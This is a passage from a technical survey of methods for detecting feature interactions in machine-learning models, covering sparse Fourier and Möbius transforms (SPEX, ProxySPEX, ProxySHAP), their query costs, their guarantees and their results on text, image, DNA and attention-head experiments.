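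The second matrix sorts sets by features 1 and 2. Now {1,3} is alone, and {2} and {2,3} share a bin whose total is 6. The asker already knows from the first matrix that {2} has coefficient 2, and subtracting it leaves 4, the coefficient of {2,3}. The two matrices together isolate all four sets, which neither does alone. This procedure, called peeling, comes from error-correcting codes. *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity* (2013) combined aliasing with peeling for exact answers, and Li and colleagues extended the method to noisy ones.

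Li and colleagues prove that three matrices with about 0.41K bins each are enough for peeling when K coefficients are nonzero and K is at most about the cube root of 2ⁿ. This assumes that the asker can recognise bins with a single coefficient. The probability of failure shrinks as K grows. Their full algorithm needs on the order of Kn queries, and noise in the answers increases this number only by a constant factor.

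The proof assumes that the nonzero coefficients all have the same size and belong to sets drawn uniformly from all 2ⁿ sets of features. When n = 100, such a set has about 50 members, but the important interactions in trained models usually involve only a handful of features. Many of these small sets can fall into the same bin. A matrix like those in the example, which sorts sets by which of eight chosen features they contain, puts 85 percent of all pairs in the bin for sets that contain none of the eight.

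### How SPEX finds the sets

Kang and colleagues based SPEX on Li and colleagues' algorithm, which in its original form failed on every problem Kang's group tried. They changed the matrices, the shifts and the decoding but left a theoretical analysis to future work, so SPEX has no proven guarantee of finding the heavy coefficients of a trained model.

SPEX fills its matrices with random bits, so any two different non-empty sets share a bin with probability 1/2ᵇ, however small the sets are. The standard settings are three matrices with b = 8, which gives 256 bins per matrix.

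The second change reduces the number of shifts. Toggling one feature at a time takes n shifts, but far fewer are enough for a set with few members if each shift toggles many features. SPEX takes its shifts from a BCH code, an error-correcting code that appends check bits to a message. Each check bit is 1 when a certain group of message bits contains an odd number of 1s. Similarly, the sign changes when a shift toggles an odd number of features in S, so each shift gives one check bit for the membership string of S. For 100 features and a code that corrects up to five errors, this takes 40 shifts.

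The decoder receives only the check bits, so it fills in 100 zeros for the message. Each member of S then counts as one error, because its bit should have been 1, and each misread sign counts as another. Decoding succeeds if there are at most five errors in total, which allows three misread signs when S is a pair but none when S has five members. The Berlekamp-Massey algorithm, published in 1969, finds the errors by algebra, without testing candidate sets one by one. When a sign is doubtful because the reading is close to zero, SPEX also tries decoding with that sign reversed, which recovers S in some cases with more than five errors.

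The whole procedure is:

1. Query the model on all 2ᵇ masks of each matrix, unshifted and with every shift.
2. Compute the bins and try to decode a set from each one.
3. Keep a decoded set only if its label matches the bin and its sign pattern explains most of the bin's readings. A wrong set would pass the label check only about once in 256 times.
4. Estimate the coefficient by averaging the sign-corrected readings over the shifts, and combine the estimates from all bins that decoded the same set.
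5. Subtract the coefficient from its bin in each of the three matrices and try those bins again, until no bin yields anything new.

Steps 2 to 5 are a form of message passing, in which bins supply estimates of coefficients and the combined estimates correct the bins. With C matrices and a code that corrects t errors, the number of queries is about C · 2ᵇ · t · log₂ n. For n = 100, the exact count is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488, where 41 is the 40 shifts plus the unshifted round. At the 100 queries a second assumed earlier for a language model, this takes about five minutes. The count is the same for any input with 93 to 215 features, and it rises only to 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 features. The method is pointless for short inputs, because with 14 features SPEX makes 21,504 queries, more than the 16,384 possible masks.

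### How large a coefficient must be

The coefficients of a trained model are never exactly zero, so every bin also contains many small ones, whose sum acts as noise in the readings. With random matrices and shifts, this noise is typically about √(R/2ᵇ), where R is the sum of the squares of all the small coefficients. In the longest film reviews, SPEX left 29 percent of the variance unexplained. If all of that variance comes from small coefficients, the noise is about 0.034σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the value function.

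SPEX would then misread about one sign in 40 for a coefficient twice as large, at 0.07σ, if the noise is roughly normal. That is one or two of the 55 shifts for an input of that length, so SPEX should usually decode a pair. At the same threshold, the tree search needs more than 50 billion queries on 1,024 features by its formula, even if no output is more than σ from its mean, while SPEX used 43,008. Part of the gap exists because the tree search is guaranteed to succeed on every bounded function. The rest comes from how the two methods scale, since halving the threshold multiplies the tree search's queries by about 16 and SPEX's by about four (b increases by 2).

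By this calculation, SPEX will fail if nearly all the weight lies in small coefficients, because the noise at b = 8 is then about σ/16 and no bin contains anything large enough to decode. Kang and colleagues also say that the algorithm depends on sparsity. A search that fails this way returns a short or empty list, which someone could mistake for a finding that the model has no interactions.

### Results on reviews and questions

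Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three text datasets. Sentiment consists of 160 film reviews, scored by a small classifier based on the language model DistilBERT. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP contains questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a paragraph. They used 100 examples from each of these two question sets, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model.

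The table shows the average faithfulness (R squared) on 10,000 fresh random masks per input. The middle column shows results for a regression on all single features and pairs, which became too slow for longer inputs, and the last column for a regression on single features only.

| Input | SPEX | Singles and pairs | Singles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | – | 0.59 |
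| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | – | 0.44 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | – | 0.53 |

SPEX scored higher than single-feature methods in every group of inputs, but the margin varied widely. On DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words, allowing interactions raised the score by only 0.04 and left more than half the variance unexplained. Where regression on all pairs was feasible, it usually scored within 0.05 of SPEX, and it did slightly better on HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences. The exception was HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, where pairwise regression scored 0.63 and SPEX scored 0.87. But on inputs that short, regression on all sets of up to four sentences was feasible and scored 0.84. SPEX's clearest advantage is therefore on long inputs, which have too many pairs and triples to list.

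HotpotQA annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question, so the interactions can also be compared with human judgments. SPEX's ten strongest interactions contained a larger share of marked sentences than those of two regression methods that consider all sets of up to three sentences. For one input of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. This agreement is encouraging, although a model can answer a question using sentences an annotator would not choose.

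Kang and colleagues also ran SPEX on a photograph that a vision-language model had described as a dog playing with a basketball. SPEX found positive interactions between grid cells showing the dog and those showing the ball, and negative interactions between different parts of the dog. Kang and colleagues interpret the negative interactions as redundancy, which is plausible here, but as the OR and AND examples showed, a negative interaction can also mean that one feature blocks another.

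### The trolley problem

In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, and pulling a lever would divert it towards one person. Kang and colleagues removed the dilemma by having the trolley head away from the people and adding that pulling the lever might strain a muscle. They asked whether it is true or false that one should not pull the lever. The right answer is "True", but OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered "False" 92.1 percent of the time.

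By Shapley value, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the error. SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar version of the trolley problem, which these words call to mind.

A later experiment, reported in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), tested this explanation by replacing words with synonyms instead of masking them, which kept the text readable. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. The Shapley values had therefore pointed to words that don't cause the error by themselves. It is less clear that all four words matter jointly, since changing only "pulling" and "lever" might have been enough.

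The explanation is specific to GPT-4o mini. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered the same question correctly only 11.8 percent of the time, SPEX found different interactions, including one among the words "you haven't yet" in the last sentence. Deleting that sentence raised Llama's accuracy to 20.8 percent, even though the sentence gives a reason for the correct answer.

Tens of thousands of queries per explanation are still too many for some uses. Butler and colleagues report that a successor, ProxySPEX, matches SPEX with about a tenth as many queries.

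### Finding ANDs by group testing

SPEX looks for Fourier coefficients, so it handles long ANDs badly. An AND has a single nonzero Möbius coefficient, which would be far easier to find. A year before *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues built a similar algorithm for Möbius coefficients in *Learning to Understand*. It relies on group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943 for screening soldiers for syphilis. If a pooled blood sample tests negative, everyone in the pool is healthy, so a few pooled tests can replace many individual ones.

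The output for a mask is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of every set whose features are all kept. Hiding a group of features therefore removes the coefficient of every set that contains any of them. If only one coefficient is nonzero, each query is a pooled test. The output drops to 0 if the hidden group contains a member of that coefficient's set and otherwise stays the same. For an AND of ten among 1,000 features, identifying the set takes about 10 × log₂(1000/10) ≈ 66 such tests, up to a constant factor.

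When there are several coefficients, the algorithm again sorts sets into bins and peels. It chooses b groups of features and queries every combination of hidden groups. A set's label records which groups the set overlaps, whereas in the Fourier version the label records whether the set shares an odd or even number of members with each row. Suppose K interactions are drawn at random from all sets of at most t features, and t grows no faster than about n^0.4. Kang and colleagues prove that the algorithm then recovers all K with probability approaching 1 as K grows, using on the order of K · t · log n queries chosen in advance.

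The theorem also has a noisy version, but this doesn't solve noise amplification. It assumes every bin's error has the same fixed variance, whereas the errors that matter in practice come from the model's outputs. With b = 8, a Möbius bin can multiply the typical error of an output by 16, while a Fourier bin divides it by 16. The assumption that interactions are located at random is also doubtful, since Kang and colleagues point out that words in strong pairs tend to appear together in strong triples too.

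The experiments show this gap between theory and use. The algorithm recovered all 100 interactions in synthetic functions with as many as 1,000 features, but the tests on real models had only about 20 features. For a breast-cancer classifier and a sentiment model, its explanations were more faithful than single-feature scores with the same number of terms. For multiple-choice questions they were hardly better, probably because a single sentence usually contained the answer. Kang and colleagues describe the setting as idealized in the published abstract.

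### Adaptive searches for Möbius coefficients

An algorithm that chooses each query after seeing the previous answers doesn't need to assume that interactions are randomly located. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) gives such an algorithm. Under mild conditions on the coefficients, it finds the k nonzero coefficients of a function of n features with at most nk − k log₂ k + k queries. For 100 coefficients and 1,000 features, this is about 99,000 queries.

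Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, reduce the dependence on n. Their algorithm first queries the unmasked input, which gives the sum of all Möbius coefficients. It then hides a group of features, which gives the sum over sets that include none of them. The difference between the two outputs is the sum over sets that include at least one. The algorithm keeps splitting the sets this way, drops every branch whose sum is 0, and subtracts the coefficients it has already found. For s interactions of at most d features each, it needs on the order of s · d · log(n/d) queries. The paper proves that no deterministic algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of about log s.

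Dropping branches with a sum of 0 is safe only if nonzero coefficients never cancel. For example, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of two features is kept, and 0 otherwise, has Möbius coefficients 1, 1 and −2. The first query returns their sum, 0, so the algorithm stops and reports no interactions. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained model, but sums close to 0 are common, and noise makes them hard to distinguish from 0. Erginbas and colleagues assume exact answers and leave noise as an open problem.

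Their tests used networks of logic gates and chemical reactions, in which the interactions are known and exact. The largest interactions in the reaction networks involved 331 features. A single AND of that size has 2³³¹ nonzero Fourier coefficients, so SPEX could not represent it.

### DNA sequences and other features with several values

Each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four letters, so four values describe it more naturally than a keep-or-hide mask. *Efficiently Computing Sparse Fourier Transforms of q-ary Functions* (2023) extends bins and shifts to features with q values. For q = 4, the basis functions take the values 1, i, −1 and −i, where i is the square root of −1. A shift moves the letter at one position a step along a fixed cycle of the four letters. This multiplies each coefficient by one of those four numbers, and the number identifies the basis function at that position.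 If the number is 1, the position is not part of the interaction.

*SHAP zero Explains Genomic Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues, 2024) uses this transform to explain many sequences at once. It computes one sparse Fourier approximation of the whole model, called a sketch. For each sequence, it converts the sketch into Möbius coefficients, and those into Shapley values and interactions, without querying the model again. When the model's answers are noisy, a sketch of s coefficients takes on the order of s · n² queries.

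They first tested the method on 26-letter sequences with TIGER, a neural network that predicts how well guide RNAs for the gene-editing system CRISPR bind to their targets. Spread over 1,038 sequences, the sketch took 6.5 seconds per sequence, compared with 109 seconds for KernelSHAP, a standard way to estimate Shapley values. SHAP-IQ, which estimates interactions of up to three letters, took about two hours. The sketch took less total time than KernelSHAP only after 61 sequences, so it would have been a poor choice for explaining a single one.

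The second model, inDelphi, predicts how cells repair a cut in DNA. The test used only 134 sequences of 40 letters each, and the method took 40 minutes against KernelSHAP's 55, a smaller advantage than in the first test. But the interactions it found made biological sense. Cells sometimes repair a cut by lining up two copies of a short motif and deleting one copy along with whatever lies between them. One of the strongest interactions was between the copies of GC at positions 17–18 and 21–22. A repair that uses these copies deletes four letters. Because DNA codes for proteins in groups of three letters, this deletion shifts the grouping, and the interaction raised the predicted rate of such shifts. The interaction between the copies of TC at positions 18–19 and 21–22 lowered the rate, since a repair that uses them deletes three letters and preserves the grouping.

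The accuracy of the explanations is limited by that of the sketch, which reproduced 82 percent of the variance for inDelphi and 55 percent for TIGER. The sketch also treats all four letters as equally likely at every position, so its Shapley values compare a sequence with random DNA. Tsui and colleagues compared these values with KernelSHAP values that used 30 real sequences as the background. The two sets correlated at 0.83 for TIGER and 0.84 for inDelphi. These correlations concern single letters, so they don't show how accurate the interactions are.

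Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024) developed FourierShap for tabular data in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*. It also computes a sparse Fourier approximation once and reuses it. They derive a closed formula for the Shapley values of a single parity function, so explaining an input takes one pass over the list of coefficients. The approximation is exact for ensembles of decision trees when the asker can see the trees. An ensemble of T trees of depth d has on the order of T · 4ᵈ nonzero coefficients, or about 6,400 for 100 trees of depth 3. For black-box models, Gorji and colleagues rely on evidence that neural networks with binary inputs tend to learn low-degree functions.

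FourierShap requires binary inputs, so a column with three colours becomes three yes-or-no features, and numerical columns are first divided into ranges. Only three of the eight combinations of the colour features describe a real colour. A search over all combinations therefore uses most of its queries on impossible inputs, such as one that is both red and blue. The model's outputs on these inputs can add coefficients that give no information about real rows of the table.

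A transform that works directly with the original values avoids such inputs. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) let each feature have its own number of values in *Efficient Algorithm for Sparse Fourier Transform of Generalized q-ary Functions*. Earlier transforms had to give every feature as many values as the feature with the most. In a protein model with 12 positions, this reduced the number of possible inputs from 8.9 × 10¹² to 8.6 × 10¹⁰. On neural networks for protein fluorescence and heart disease, the new algorithm needed up to 13 times fewer queries. Its guarantee again assumes that the nonzero coefficients are scattered uniformly over all possible combinations.

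## Fitting a surrogate and reading interactions from it

SPEX designs its masks so that the model's answers show which sets of inputs matter. A simpler approach is to draw masks at random, fit a surrogate to the answers and read the interactions from the surrogate. Any regression method works as long as we can compute the interactions of the function it produces. The masks don't depend on the regression method, so we can try several methods on the same answers.

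### Regression on all small sets

Random masks are enough to estimate any single coefficient by averaging, and the same masks serve for every set. Suppose that |f(x)| ≤ 1 and that there are D sets of at most d features. By Hoeffding's inequality, all D estimates are within θ/4 of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ after

(32/θ²) ln(2D/δ) queries.

If we list the sets whose estimates are at least 3θ/4 in absolute value, both guarantees of the tree search hold for sets of up to d features. For 1,000 features, θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this takes about 3,100 queries when d = 3. The tree search's bound is 16 million queries, but it covers sets of every size. The obstacle here is computation. Raising d to 5 increases the number of queries only to about 4,500, but the number of sets grows from 167 million to 8.3 trillion, and each needs its own average.

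An accurate surrogate requires more than the heavy coefficients, because many light ones can add up. The classic low-degree algorithm of Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan estimates and keeps all D coefficients, so their errors add up, and the number of queries grows as nᵈ log n. *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) reduces this to order log n for fixed d and accuracy. Its algorithm assumes that f has degree at most d and outputs between −1 and 1, and it keeps only coefficients whose estimates exceed a cutoff.

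Dropping the rest does little harm because such a function can't have much of its weight spread over small coefficients. When d = 1, setting each xᵢ to match the sign of its coefficient makes the output equal the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The output is at most 1, so that sum is too. If every dropped coefficient is below 0.01 in absolute value, their squares therefore add up to at most 0.01. For larger d, Eskenazis and Ivanisvili use the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality, a result from the 1930s that gives a similar limit.

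The constant in front of the logarithm is large. Learning pairwise interactions among 1,000 features with a mean squared error of 0.1 takes more than ten million masks, according to the formula in the proof. The error is also relative to the largest possible output, which can be much larger than a typical output. The function (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n from the section on tree search has a maximum of √n, so we must divide it by √n before the theorem applies. With 1,000 features, its mean square is then 0.001, so a surrogate that always outputs 0 meets most accuracy targets. The assumption about degree is less of a problem for trained models, because *Low-degree learning and the metric entropy of polynomials* (2022) extends the approach to functions with most, but not necessarily all, of their weight on a few small sets.

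Estimating each coefficient separately takes more queries than necessary, because the other terms act as noise. In the running example g, estimating the coefficient of {1,3}, which is 0.8, from 100 random masks gives a typical error of 0.03. The answers are exact, but the terms 0.3x₂ and 0.1x₄ don't quite average out. A joint regression on all the parity functions can account for these terms. The usual choice is the LASSO, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly 0, so the regression can work with far fewer masks than candidate sets.

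Stobbe and Krause (2012) prove in *Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* that on the order of k log⁴ n random masks are enough to determine a function with k nonzero coefficients exactly, provided we know a collection of sets that contains all k. In one of their examples, each query splits the nodes of a hidden graph into two groups and returns the number of edges between them. An edge between nodes i and j adds ½(1 − xᵢxⱼ) to the answer, so apart from the constant, only pairs joined by an edge have nonzero coefficients, and the number of queries needed depends mainly on the number of edges.

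The version in *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Hazan, Klivans and Yuan, 2017) suits trained models better because they have many small coefficients. It requires only that nearly all the weight lies on sets of at most d features and that the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most L. The LASSO then needs on the order of (L²/ε) d log n random queries, up to further logarithmic factors, to reach a mean squared error of ε. For the ensemble of 100 trees in the section on tree search, with L = 80 and ε = 0.1, the factor L²/ε is 64,000, compared with about 400 billion for the corresponding factor in the tree search.

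The computation still grows as nᵈ. With 10,000 masks and all triples among 1,000 features, the regression table has 1.7 trillion entries. Hazan and colleagues could accept this because their features were settings for training a neural network and each query was a full training run, which took far longer than the regression. Explaining a long text involves many more features and much faster queries. *Efficiently Learning Fourier Sparse Set Functions* (Amrollahi, Zandieh and colleagues, 2019) avoids listing all nᵈ sets and needs on the order of kd log n queries, but it also assumes that only k coefficients are nonzero.

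Another way to shorten the list is to choose the terms in advance. *PolySHAP* (2026) fits a regression on any chosen collection of interactions and computes Shapley values from the result. This improves the Shapley values, but someone looking for unknown interactions wouldn't know which ones to include. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) fits only the odd part of the function, since sets with an even number of members don't affect Shapley values. For g, the odd part is 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₄, which leaves out the interaction we want to find.

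### Hierarchy and boosted trees

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoid the list by using a pattern they observed in language models: when a set of features has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. To measure this, they take the k sets with the largest coefficients and score each one by removing one feature at a time and finding the share of the resulting subsets that are also among the k. The direct subset rate is the average score. If the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, the first three sets score 1. The set {1,3} scores ½, because {1} is among the four and {3} is not, so the rate is 7/8.

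Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned photographs until its surrogate reproduced more than 90 percent of the variance, then computed the rate from the surrogate's coefficients. The rate was above 80 percent for every k they tried. This is partly due to the measure itself, since every coefficient on a single feature scores 1 as long as the average output is among the k largest coefficients. The Fourier basis also raises the rate, because an AND has equally large coefficients on all subsets of its features. A model that mostly computes ANDs will therefore look hierarchical even if no subset has an effect of its own.

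This pattern suits decision trees. A tree-growing program splits first on a feature that changes the average output, then looks within each branch for the next feature that does. It can therefore learn a "staircase" such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ one feature at a time. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves that trees grown this way can learn a function of a few features with on the order of log n samples if it has a version of this staircase property. Without the property, they need exponentially many samples in n.

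ProxySPEX uses gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many trees in which each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. It works as follows:

1. Query the model on uniformly random masks.
2. Fit boosted trees to the answers, and choose their depth and number by cross-validation.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest. On reviews and captioned photographs, about 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy.
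4. Fit the kept coefficients to the original answers again by regression, if this reduces the cross-validation error.

### Computing the Fourier coefficients of a tree

For step 3, Butler and colleagues use a recursion from Gorji and colleagues that starts at the leaves and works up to the root. Suppose a node splits on feature i. Let a(x) be the function computed by the branch where feature i is hidden, and b(x) the function computed by the branch where it is kept. The node then computes

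½(1 − xᵢ) a(x) + ½(1 + xᵢ) b(x).

For every set S that has a coefficient in either branch, the node therefore has coefficient (â(S) + b̂(S))/2 on S and (b̂(S) − â(S))/2 on S ∪ {i}.

Take a tree of depth 2 that reproduces the "never fails" scores. It splits on "never" at the root and on "fails" in both branches, and its leaves hold the scores 0, −2, −2 and 2. The recursion gives:

| Node | Constant | {never} | {fails} | Both words |
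|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" hidden | (0 − 2)/2 = −1 | – | (−2 − 0)/2 = −1 | – |
| "never" kept | (−2 + 2)/2 = 0 | – | (2 + 2)/2 = 2 | – |
| Root | (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 | (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 | (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 |

The last row is the expansion from the first section. For an ensemble, we add up the coefficients of its trees. A tree of depth d has up to about 4ᵈ coefficients, so 5,000 trees of depth 5, one of the settings that Butler and colleagues tried, could have about five million. None of this requires further queries to the model.

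### Fewer queries than SPEX

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, on the question sets HotpotQA and DROP, and on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with captions. For MS-COCO, the features were 48 image patches and the words of the caption, and the output measured how well the vision-language model CLIP matched the two. The tenfold reduction in model runs mentioned earlier applies at equal faithfulness on the reviews and photographs. Total time fell only about threefold for the small sentiment model and about fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

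Averaged over the four datasets, the faithfulness of ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 percent higher than that of a LASSO on single features, depending on the number of masks. The gap grew with more masks, because a LASSO without interaction terms soon stops improving. In another test, each method chose the features whose removal should change the output most. Removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20 percent more than removing the LASSO's. With the same number of masks, SPEX beat the LASSO in this test only on film reviews.

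The tenfold reduction in queries probably doesn't hold for inputs of every length. The smallest number of masks used in these tests was 2n log₂ n, which is about 1,300 for 100 features and 20,000 for 1,000. SPEX needs 31,488 and 43,008 queries, respectively. If the number ProxySPEX needs grows as n log n, its advantage shrinks from a factor of about 24 at 100 features to about 2 at 1,000. Butler and colleagues chose this growth rate by analogy with results on sparse regression, so the true requirement may be lower.

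A more faithful surrogate isn't always easier to understand. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single-feature scores. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes the related criticism that the annotations used to check SPEX's output were flat lists, so agreement with them doesn't show that people can understand the interactions.

### Training images and attention heads as features

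Features can also be training examples. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A mask chooses which images to train on, and the output is the trained network's margin in favor of the correct class for one test image. Each query therefore requires training a network. Other researchers had already trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data, so Butler and colleagues could reuse those results.

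For 60 test images, Butler and colleagues looked for pairs of training images that reinforce each other (synergistic) and pairs that duplicate each other's information (redundant). The redundant pairs were visibly similar, but the synergistic pairs are harder to judge, and the researchers note that their rule for finding them sometimes returns redundant images instead. They ranked the pairs by Möbius coefficient, which compares training on both images, on one and on none, with all other images left out. The surrogate was fitted to networks trained on 25,000 images each, so computing these coefficients requires extrapolating to training sets of at most two images.

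The second study concerned attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between positions in a text. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers of 32 heads each. Butler and colleagues took three layers at a time, treated their 96 heads as features, and switched off random subsets of them. Switching off heads requires access to the model's internals, but ProxySPEX used only the resulting accuracy on 120 multiple-choice history questions. Running 5,000 subsets took about two and a half hours.

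They then chose which heads to keep, for a given number of heads, by maximising the surrogate. On the 111 remaining questions, the models pruned this way were more accurate than those chosen by the LASSO or as the best of 5,000 random subsets. With so few questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 65 percent is about 4.5 points, so the consistent ranking across layers and pruning levels is better evidence than any single gap in accuracy. In the surrogates, interactions between heads of the same layer also accounted for a larger share of the variance in the last three layers than in the first three.

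### ProxySHAP: from leaves to interactions

ProxySHAP, a 2026 method by Thies and colleagues, computes Shapley and Banzhaf interactions directly from the leaves of the trees, without needing Fourier coefficients. A leaf contributes to the interaction of a set S only if its path tests every feature in S. If the leaf has output c, its path tests q different features, and S contains s features, then the leaf contributes c/2^(q−s) to the Banzhaf interaction index, with the sign reversed if the path requires an odd number of the features in S to be hidden. In the "never fails" tree, the four leaves contribute 0, 2, 2 and 2 to the pair, which gives the index of 6 from the earlier table.

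Other indices, including the Shapley interaction index, need only different weights. Computing each interaction takes one pass over the leaves, so the time grows with the size of the trees rather than with 4ᵈ. In most tests, this method was at least twice as fast as extracting Fourier coefficients and converting them, and sometimes more than 10,000 times as fast.

It also avoids a loss of accuracy. The version of ProxySPEX that Thies and colleagues tested keeps only enough coefficients to cover 95 percent of the trees' squared weight. Discarding the rest lowers R squared only slightly, but the conversion to interactions of s features multiplies the missing coefficients by 2ˢ. When they raised the cutoff towards 100 percent, ProxySPEX's results got closer to ProxySHAP's but required much more computation.

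The trees never fit the model perfectly, so their interactions differ somewhat from the model's. Because interaction indices are linear, the model's interaction is the trees' interaction plus that of the residual, which is the model's output minus the trees' output. ProxySHAP can estimate the residual's interaction as a weighted average of the residuals, using the answers it already has. With this correction, the result is exact once the asker has queried all 2ⁿ masks.

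With fewer masks, the correction can make things worse, and the risk grows with the number of features in the interaction. For example, the Shapley interaction of a pair among 100 features gives a weight of 1/99 to the one mask that keeps only that pair. ProxySHAP first draws how many features to keep and then which ones, so this mask comes up about once in 500,000 draws. To compensate, the estimator must multiply the mask's residual by about 5,000. For a triple, the corresponding mask comes up once in 16 million draws and the multiplier is about 167,000. Most samples don't contain the mask, and those that do give estimates that are far too large or too small. This is why the variance bound mentioned earlier is of order nᵏ⁻¹.

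Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, it is worthwhile only if the number of masks is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where k is the size of the largest interactions. In their tests, the correction was useful for pairwise Shapley interactions among up to 90 features when the budget was large. For three-way interactions, it increased the error when there were more than 30 features, even with a large budget.

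ProxySHAP was compared with five other methods on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image-text pairs. It usually had the lowest error for both small and large budgets, often by several orders of magnitude. However, KernelSHAP-IQ, a weighted regression on interaction terms, was sometimes better for pairwise interactions among about 30 features when many masks were used. On image-text pairs for CLIP, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX, and without the correction it took about a tenth of the time.

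These tests partly favour tree surrogates. Thies and colleagues measured errors against the true interactions, which they could compute by querying every mask only for up to 25 features. For larger tables, they explained tree models, whose interactions they could extract exactly, and boosted trees imitate other boosted trees well. ProxySHAP also did best on several kinds of models that aren't trees, but this wasn't checked on the tables with more than 1,000 columns. The comparison with ProxySPEX is also limited, because both methods used the same trees with default settings, whereas ProxySPEX normally tunes its own.

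### What a good fit guarantees

Boosted trees, like greedy selection, handle the running example g badly because neither feature 1 nor feature 3 has any effect by itself. A tree may still split on one of them by chance, and the other then has a large effect within each branch. With thousands of trees, this can happen often enough to find a pair. For a parity of five features, the same path must contain four such chance splits in a row, which is very unlikely with 1,000 features.

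Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness with a function that had coefficients for ten random sets of five features but none for their subsets. Boosted trees fitted it poorly. SPEX's decoding works best on this kind of function, because it has few coefficients and their sets are scattered. The saving in queries therefore depends on the hierarchy, which someone querying a new model can't confirm in advance.

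The asker can at least detect a poor fit by estimating R², the faithfulness over all masks, from fresh random masks. By Parseval's identity, the squared errors of all the surrogate's coefficients sum to (1 − R²)σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the value function. No coefficient can therefore be wrong by more than σ√(1 − R²), including those missing from the surrogate. This bound holds for any model and any fitting method. At R² = 0.99, every missed coefficient is at most 0.1σ. At 0.6, which is typical of the question-answering results for SPEX, the surrogate could be missing a coefficient of 0.63σ. The tree search guarantees in advance that it will find every coefficient above the threshold, while here the asker learns only after fitting how large a missed one could be.

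Even an excellent fit can be wrong about the unmasked input. If a model outputs x₁ plus the AND of ten features discussed earlier, the surrogate x₁ has an R² of 0.999 but misses the AND completely. Ruling out such errors requires bounding the error at every mask. *Tight $L_\infty$ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) proves that this takes on the order of nᵈ queries for functions of degree d, and nᵈ⁺¹ if the answers are noisy. With exact answers and interactions up to pairs among 1,000 features, a deterministic method needs 500,501 queries, one for each possible coefficient.

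They focus on optimisation, where such errors do the most damage because the mask that maximises a surrogate is often one where the surrogate overestimates the true function. They illustrate this with a surrogate whose maximum lies where the true function is lowest. That surrogate's average error is larger than the standard deviation of the true function, so its R² is negative and a check on fresh masks would reject it, but subtler cases would pass. Choosing attention heads by maximising a surrogate carries this risk, so Butler and colleagues were right to judge the chosen heads by running the pruned model on new questions.

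## Real-valued inputs and dependent features

Most of the guarantees so far assume that each feature takes only a few values and that the features are independent. The searches rely on the first assumption, and the parity functions are orthogonal only under the second. A table of patients or loans violates both, because columns such as age, income and blood pressure can take any value in a range and vary together. Either assumption can also fail alone, since two yes-or-no columns can be strongly correlated, and the settings of a physics simulation are often continuous but independent.

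Keep-or-hide masks avoid both problems. Each feature has two states whatever its type, and the learner draws the states independently, so every guarantee for the value function still holds. But the value function covers only one row of the table, and an interaction between numerical columns can change from row to row. In a model of medical insurance costs that Oh examined, the part of smoking's effect that depends on other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. An explanation of one customer's prediction would show only one of the two signs.

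Oh also describes a way to save queries on wide tables. For each feature, the method compares the explained row with rows from the data and measures the interaction between that feature and all the others together. It ranks the features by the average absolute size of this interaction, then tests pairs among the top 12. With 100 columns and 100 data rows, this takes about 27,000 model runs, compared with about 505,000 for testing all pairs. On the running example g, the score is 0.8 for features 1 and 3 and 0 for features 2 and 4, so the ranking keeps only the two features that greedy selection did not select.

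### Cutting values into bins

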